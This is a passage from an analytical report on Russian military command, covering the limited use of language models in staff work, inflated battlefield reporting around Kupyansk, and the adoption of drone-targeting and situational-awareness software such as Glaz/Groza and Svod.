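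The low rating is compatible with the deputy defence minister's claim in July 2026 that command bodies use a language model daily, because a readiness level applies to a particular job. A model that drafts letters and finds regulations can be in daily use while one that reads conflicting combat reports and recommends an attack is still a research project. The rating also looks out of date as a measure of the underlying technology. By 2026 anyone could download capable models that read Russian, and Bondar reports that Russian developers were already adapting foreign models such as Qwen and Mistral for military use. The makers of Platform-GNS planned to add support for language models in 2025 and 2026.

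### What faster paperwork would save

Even a model that did only office work could speed up command, because documents take up over 55% of commanders' time. If the same share applied to a headquarters that needs ten hours from receiving a task to issuing its orders, documents would take more than 5.5 of those hours.

A language model that halves the paperwork would save 2.75 hours of the ten-hour cycle, so the orders would go out after 7.25 hours. If analysis of the enemy takes two hours, software that made it instant would cut the cycle to eight hours. The paperwork would still take 5.5 hours even if the software did everything else instantly.

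A language model would probably save less than 2.75 hours, because the 55% covers presenting and approving documents as well as drafting them. If drafting takes three of the 5.5 hours and the model halves only that, it saves an hour and a half, minus the time an officer spends checking the text. Staff can also write some documents while other work continues, so faster drafting may not get the orders out any sooner. The rest of the delay depends on how many superiors have to sign, and the ministry could shorten that without software, as it did when it cut the stages from 16 to five.

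### The limits of reading journals

Articles in *Military Thought* are often proposals. A claim that software will forecast losses may refer to a funded programme, a laboratory experiment or a wish, and a reader outside the ministry can rarely tell which. The military doesn't publish the results of secret acceptance trials in the journal, so a system the centre installed could look the same in print as one the ministry quietly abandoned.

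Complaints in the journals are better evidence, although an institute that wants a bigger budget has reason to stress how much work remains. The complaints about separate chains and incompatible data are convincing mainly because different people made them, years apart.

Western studies that repeat the same claim support it much less than independent sources would. Zysk's account of the combat control information system cites Eurasia Daily Monitor, which had relied on Izvestia, so the later study adds no independent evidence about the system.

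Bondar's use of Telegram channels improved on earlier methods because the channels' members build or use the software they discuss. But they work on drones, maps and artillery, and few are likely to have seen inside a command post in Moscow. Analysts studying the centre still depend on journals, press reports and the ministry's own statements, and the centre's absence from the CSIS paper does not mean it has no AI.

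## What the war in Ukraine shows about Russian command systems

Since 2022, observers have learned a lot about the software that Russian drone crews and artillery batteries use, but much less about the centre. Most wartime evidence therefore concerns the centre only indirectly, through the reports it receives and the orders it sends.

### The tactical system that failed in the field

Russian authorities once presented the Unified Tactical-Level Control System as their breakthrough in digital command. It combined secure radios, on-board computers and data links so that units would see the same picture of the battle in real time. The army reportedly used it in the Kavkaz-2016 exercise, and it had reached production by 2018. Field reports summarised by CSIS later described unreliable data links, uneven integration across units and little resistance to jamming.

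An exercise may not expose these faults, since the organisers choose which units take part and how much jamming they face. In a war, a broken link leaves an old position on the map, and a unit that never received the equipment does not appear on it. Bondar, the CSIS paper's author, does not name the units or date the reports, so it is hard to tell how often the system failed.

The civilian apps they used instead are better evidence. Troops marked targets in AlpineQuest, a map application for hikers, and streamed drone video over Discord, a chat service for gamers. In early 2025 a doctored copy of AlpineQuest sent users' locations and files to an outsider. Many units kept using Discord after Russia banned it in 2024. Troops with a working military system would have had little reason to accept those risks.

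### The centre during the invasion

On 1 March 2022, less than a week into the invasion, TASS filmed Shoigu at the centre in a video conference with his senior operational commanders. Ripley (2022), writing for the defence publication Janes, described the centre as coordinating the operation at the strategic level. Below it, the headquarters of four military districts each ran part of the invasion, an arrangement Russia had never tried before. Western intelligence sources told Ripley that this had done much to slow the advance. One official said the scale went beyond anything Russian forces had trained for. Senior officers went forward to restore order, and Ukrainian fire killed a deputy army commander and the commanders of a division and a regiment.

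Waller and Gorenburg explain that Russia at first had no single commander for the whole war, so the General Staff had to coordinate the military districts. Moscow later appointed one, and in January 2023 it gave the job to Gerasimov, with a staff drawn from the General Staff. It is not known how much of this work went through the National Defence Control Centre.

The video links evidently worked in March 2022. But even when four headquarters are linked and software recommends which should get the aircraft first, someone still needs the authority to impose that decision.

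The command system also wasn't the only cause of Russia's failures in 2022. A US Army study, *An Assessment of the Initial Period of War* (2022), argues that the political decision to fight a "special military operation" almost certainly changed the General Staff's planning, because Russian theory places such an operation below the level of war. The General Staff therefore set aside its own concept for opening a major war. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine*, a 2022 report by Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi and three colleagues for the London research institute RUSI, describes a ten-day plan with no fallback. The secrecy that deceived Ukraine also left Russian units unprepared to carry out the plan.

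### Whether the reports sent upward were true

Zabrodskyi and colleagues also concluded that Russian forces are easy to deceive, partly because they cannot combine information quickly and partly because they reward dishonest reporting. They based this conclusion on data from the Ukrainian General Staff, much of it still secret, and RUSI asks readers to treat the report as testimony.

In a September 2022 AFP report on SpaceWar, the military historian Chris Owen cited Ukrainian intercepts in which Russian soldiers described false reports of success and the attacks that resulted. Owen thought reports were probably badly distorted by the time they reached the ministry and Putin. The intercepts come from one side in the war, and Owen's view of what reached the ministry and Putin is an inference from them.

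ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 22, 2025* (2025) relays a Financial Times report in which two unnamed officials said that the military regularly gives Putin updates that inflate Ukrainian casualties and play down failures. Gerasimov, who directly oversees the centre, is responsible for those updates.

The best-documented case is the city of Kupyansk. Putin said on 27 November 2025 that Russia fully controlled it, and repeated this twice in December. On 22 December a Ukrainian military spokesman said that Ukrainian troops were clearing the last encircled Russians out of the city. Re: Russia's *30.06 War Analytics* (2026) concluded that Russian troops had entered the city at one point and that the Ukrainians had then apparently pushed them back or destroyed them, which the Russian command denied.

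Russian bloggers who support the war were angry about it. One complained that announcing the capture too early had caused needless losses. Another, according to Euromaidan Press, accused the command of inventing gains and withdrawing reserves from Kupyansk too soon. These writers want Russia to win, so their criticism is more persuasive than the same criticism from Kyiv.

It is less clear that the centre itself had a false picture. Re: Russia suspects that Putin repeated the claim deliberately, and ISW thinks he exaggerates reports that others have already inflated. The duty shift in Moscow may have had a more accurate map than Putin's account suggested. But if the blogger is right about the reserves, somebody moved troops because of a victory that had not happened, which propaganda doesn't explain. Software that recommended where to send reserves would have made the same mistake if given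 the same reports.

### Why AI might not help

Luzin's article *Artificial intelligence in the Russian army*, written for the online journal Riddle, apparently before the invasion, offers a reason why better equipment might change little. He accepted that Russia had built a full range of control systems, from those for individual soldiers to those at the centre. But he said that officers and junior commanders lacked the training to use them well, and that the army's way of making decisions limited them further. He argued that AI could not close this gap and might widen it.

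One reason is that once a unified network lets Moscow see every unit, junior officers can leave decisions to Moscow, and the centre ends up handling matters that somebody lower down should have settled. Luzin's example is from autumn 2020, when Russia sent peacekeepers to Nagorno-Karabakh and the centre itself directed their transfer from a Volga base to the airfield. He also expected some officers to follow a machine's advice to avoid blame, and others to ignore the machine completely.

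The peacekeepers are weak evidence on their own, since a deployment to a ceasefire line abroad is politically delicate and Moscow might have watched it closely with any equipment. The war in Ukraine is a better test. Zabrodskyi and colleagues report that in the 2022 Donbas offensive, the Russians directed artillery from higher headquarters because they were short of trained fire controllers. A unit with its own drones could hit a target within three to five minutes of detecting it. Going through a fire-control headquarters took 20 to 30 minutes at the tactical level and around 48 hours at the operational level, because staff added each new target to the bottom of a list and worked through it in order.

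A lack of training moved decisions up the chain of command, where they took longer, much as Luzin had predicted. But the case also counts a little against him, because a fairly simple program that listed urgent targets first would have helped, even with the same officers.

It would have been less useful for planning. A British assessment of October 2022, which the Kyiv Post carried, noted that Russian doctrine leaves plans largely to the commander personally, whereas a Western army would share the work across a staff. By then Russia had dismissed four of the five generals who had directly commanded parts of the invasion in February. Each new general had to start again with less staff help than a Western successor would have had.

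### Faster strikes at the front

Drones now carry out up to 80% of Russian fire missions, according to a deputy head of Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces quoted by CSIS. Developers have therefore concentrated on connecting drones to guns. Their most successful product is Glaz/Groza ("Eye" and "Thunderstorm"), a set of programs by an unknown developer that links drone operators, a shared digital map, the officers who direct fire, and the gun crews. It passes on a target's location, does the firing calculations and sends back what the drone sees afterwards so the crew can correct its aim.

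Bondar dates the system's development to 2023 and its first trials in combat units to early 2024. By August 2025, drone and artillery units were using it routinely, and an artillery academy had added it to its curriculum. Bondar credits it with cutting the time between detection and impact from hours to a few minutes.

The "hours to minutes" comparison probably overstates the software's effect. In 2022, before Glaz/Groza existed, the best-equipped units needed only three to five minutes to strike, and the tactical headquarters needed 20 to 30. A battery that switched from the slower method to the faster one would strike four to ten times sooner, which is still a big improvement. The main gain may be that many ordinary units can now strike as quickly as only some could before.

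Nothing in this sequence needs AI. The software reads a location from the drone's data and looks up firing tables, which is ordinary computing. But it partly addresses Luzin's point, because a crew with little training can work faster when a program does the calculations. One drone school teaches the whole package in ten days.

### The drone database

In mid-2025 Belousov ordered a single database of the losses that Russian drones inflict. In late August the ministry released a video in which staff of the "Centre" force grouping, one of Russia's six in the war, told him they had built and filled it. Their software collected operators' reports automatically and, they said, covered every class of drone in use. Each operator's footage carries a personal identification number, so instructors can see whose skills are improving. The footage also becomes training data for AI.

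Bondar thinks the video is most likely part of a propaganda effort but still informative about what the military is working on. Bondar also writes that linking footage to its operator leaves no room to falsify results. That claim is too strong, because the link shows who filmed a strike but not whether the vehicle was already a wreck. Still, a commander who has to attach video will find it harder to invent a destroyed tank, and the reporting problem is serious enough that even a partial check matters. However, the database covers strikes, not control of territory, so it would not have shown who held Kupyansk.

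In early 2025, Russian military scholars wrote that their forces still had no full system for managing drones and were 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine, which already had one in Delta, its battlefield awareness system. On that estimate, Russia would reach Ukraine's early-2025 level between the second half of 2026 and early 2027, though Ukraine would presumably have advanced further by then. Scholars who want the ministry to build such a system have a reason to stress how far behind Russia is.

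### Svod

Belousov announced Svod in August 2025, after about a year of development. Bondar could not tell whether it was a new design or a rearrangement of older projects. The "Centre" grouping tried it first. In December 2025 Belousov ordered the military to introduce it in all the groupings by September 2026. Shcherbinin told Kommersant in November 2026 that the military had met the deadline. He said all six groupings had used Svod's services "to some extent" in September.

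That wording could describe a few dozen users in each grouping or many thousands. Shcherbinin gave no number, but said the next task was to add users, train instructors and extend Svod to more levels of command. RIA Novosti's headline described the system as "tested" in all six groupings, which may be the safer word. Shcherbinin's account of user support sounds more like a product in real use. He said soldiers report faults by secure telephone, messenger or chatbot, and developers send a corrected version to everybody.

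Svod shows troops nearby enemy drones, jamming, obstacles on the ground and other features of their situation, and lets neighbouring units exchange targets. Both commanders and private soldiers can use it. Shcherbinin insists that it is not an automated control system, which would also carry orders. For example, Svod might show a battery commander a target that a neighbouring unit has found, but the order to fire on it would come by another route. In practice the distinction is a little blurred, since a unit that passes on a target is partly asking its neighbour to fire on it.

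Foreign accounts make Svod sound more advanced. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Rolling Out an AI Command System Called Svod*, citing Forbes, describes AI-driven modelling that helps tactical officers decide what to do. *Russian SVOD and Tactical C2 Integration*, a short March 2026 paper from C2COE, a NATO-affiliated centre that studies command and control, gives a more cautious assessment. Major Jaap Verbruggen, who wrote it, judged from the available reports that Svod mainly automates data filtering and target ranking. He called it a tool for the tactical level and warned that jamming or a cyberattack could quickly remove its advantage if it depends on central servers or heavy data traffic. The Unified Tactical-Level Control System had much the same weakness.

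Verbruggen drew partly on the CSIS paper and gave no measurements. Zvezda, the Defence Ministry's television channel, cites an earlier statement by Shcherbinin that the new awareness system had made Russian troops more effective, but gives no figures either. There is no known independent report on how well Svod performs in combat.

### Has the ministry given up on one big system?

CSIS concludes that Russia no longer prioritises a single automated control system running from the trenches to the top leadership, and has shifted its effort to single-purpose battlefield tools. The timing of the drone software and the ministry's September 2025 technical council on a common system for managing drones both support this conclusion.

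However, Bondar's sources would tend to favour that conclusion. Many of the engineers and volunteers on the roughly 150 Telegram channels Bondar followed compete with the official systems they criticise, and want to impress donors and units. Official media show the ministry's successes. Ukrainian military contacts, who told CSIS about Astra-M, a possible Russian counterpart to Delta, see what Russian troops use at the front but also have an interest in how Western governments judge the threat. Secret work on a strategic system would be unlikely to appear in any of these sources, so the paper provides strong evidence that battlefield software has grown but weaker evidence that the larger project has shrunk.

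Shcherbinin's remarks could also mean only that the ministry is starting at the lower levels of command this time and working up. He spoke of automated control systems as separate from Svod, did not suggest that the ministry had dropped them, and plans to extend Svod to more levels.

### Fast strikes and slow decisions

Faster targeting does not show that decisions at the top have become faster, because the two involve different work. A strike requires a drone operator and a gun crew to agree on one location, while moving a reserve division from one part of the front to another requires somebody to judge which reports are true, overrule the general who has to give it up and find the trains. Those steps could still take two days even if every strike took 25 minutes less.

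There could be indirect effects on headquarters. Units that deal with their own targets send fewer requests upward, and drone footage lets headquarters check what commanders claim. But Russian forces say they hit roughly 300 targets a day, and each strike can add video and a record for somebody to sort. Without good software for this, headquarters would face the overload that Luzin expected.

Glaz/Groza was already in routine use when Putin announced the capture of Kupyansk, so quick strikes at the front did not prevent a false account at the top of the command. Nobody has published timings from 2022 or later that would show whether decisions at the centre have become faster.
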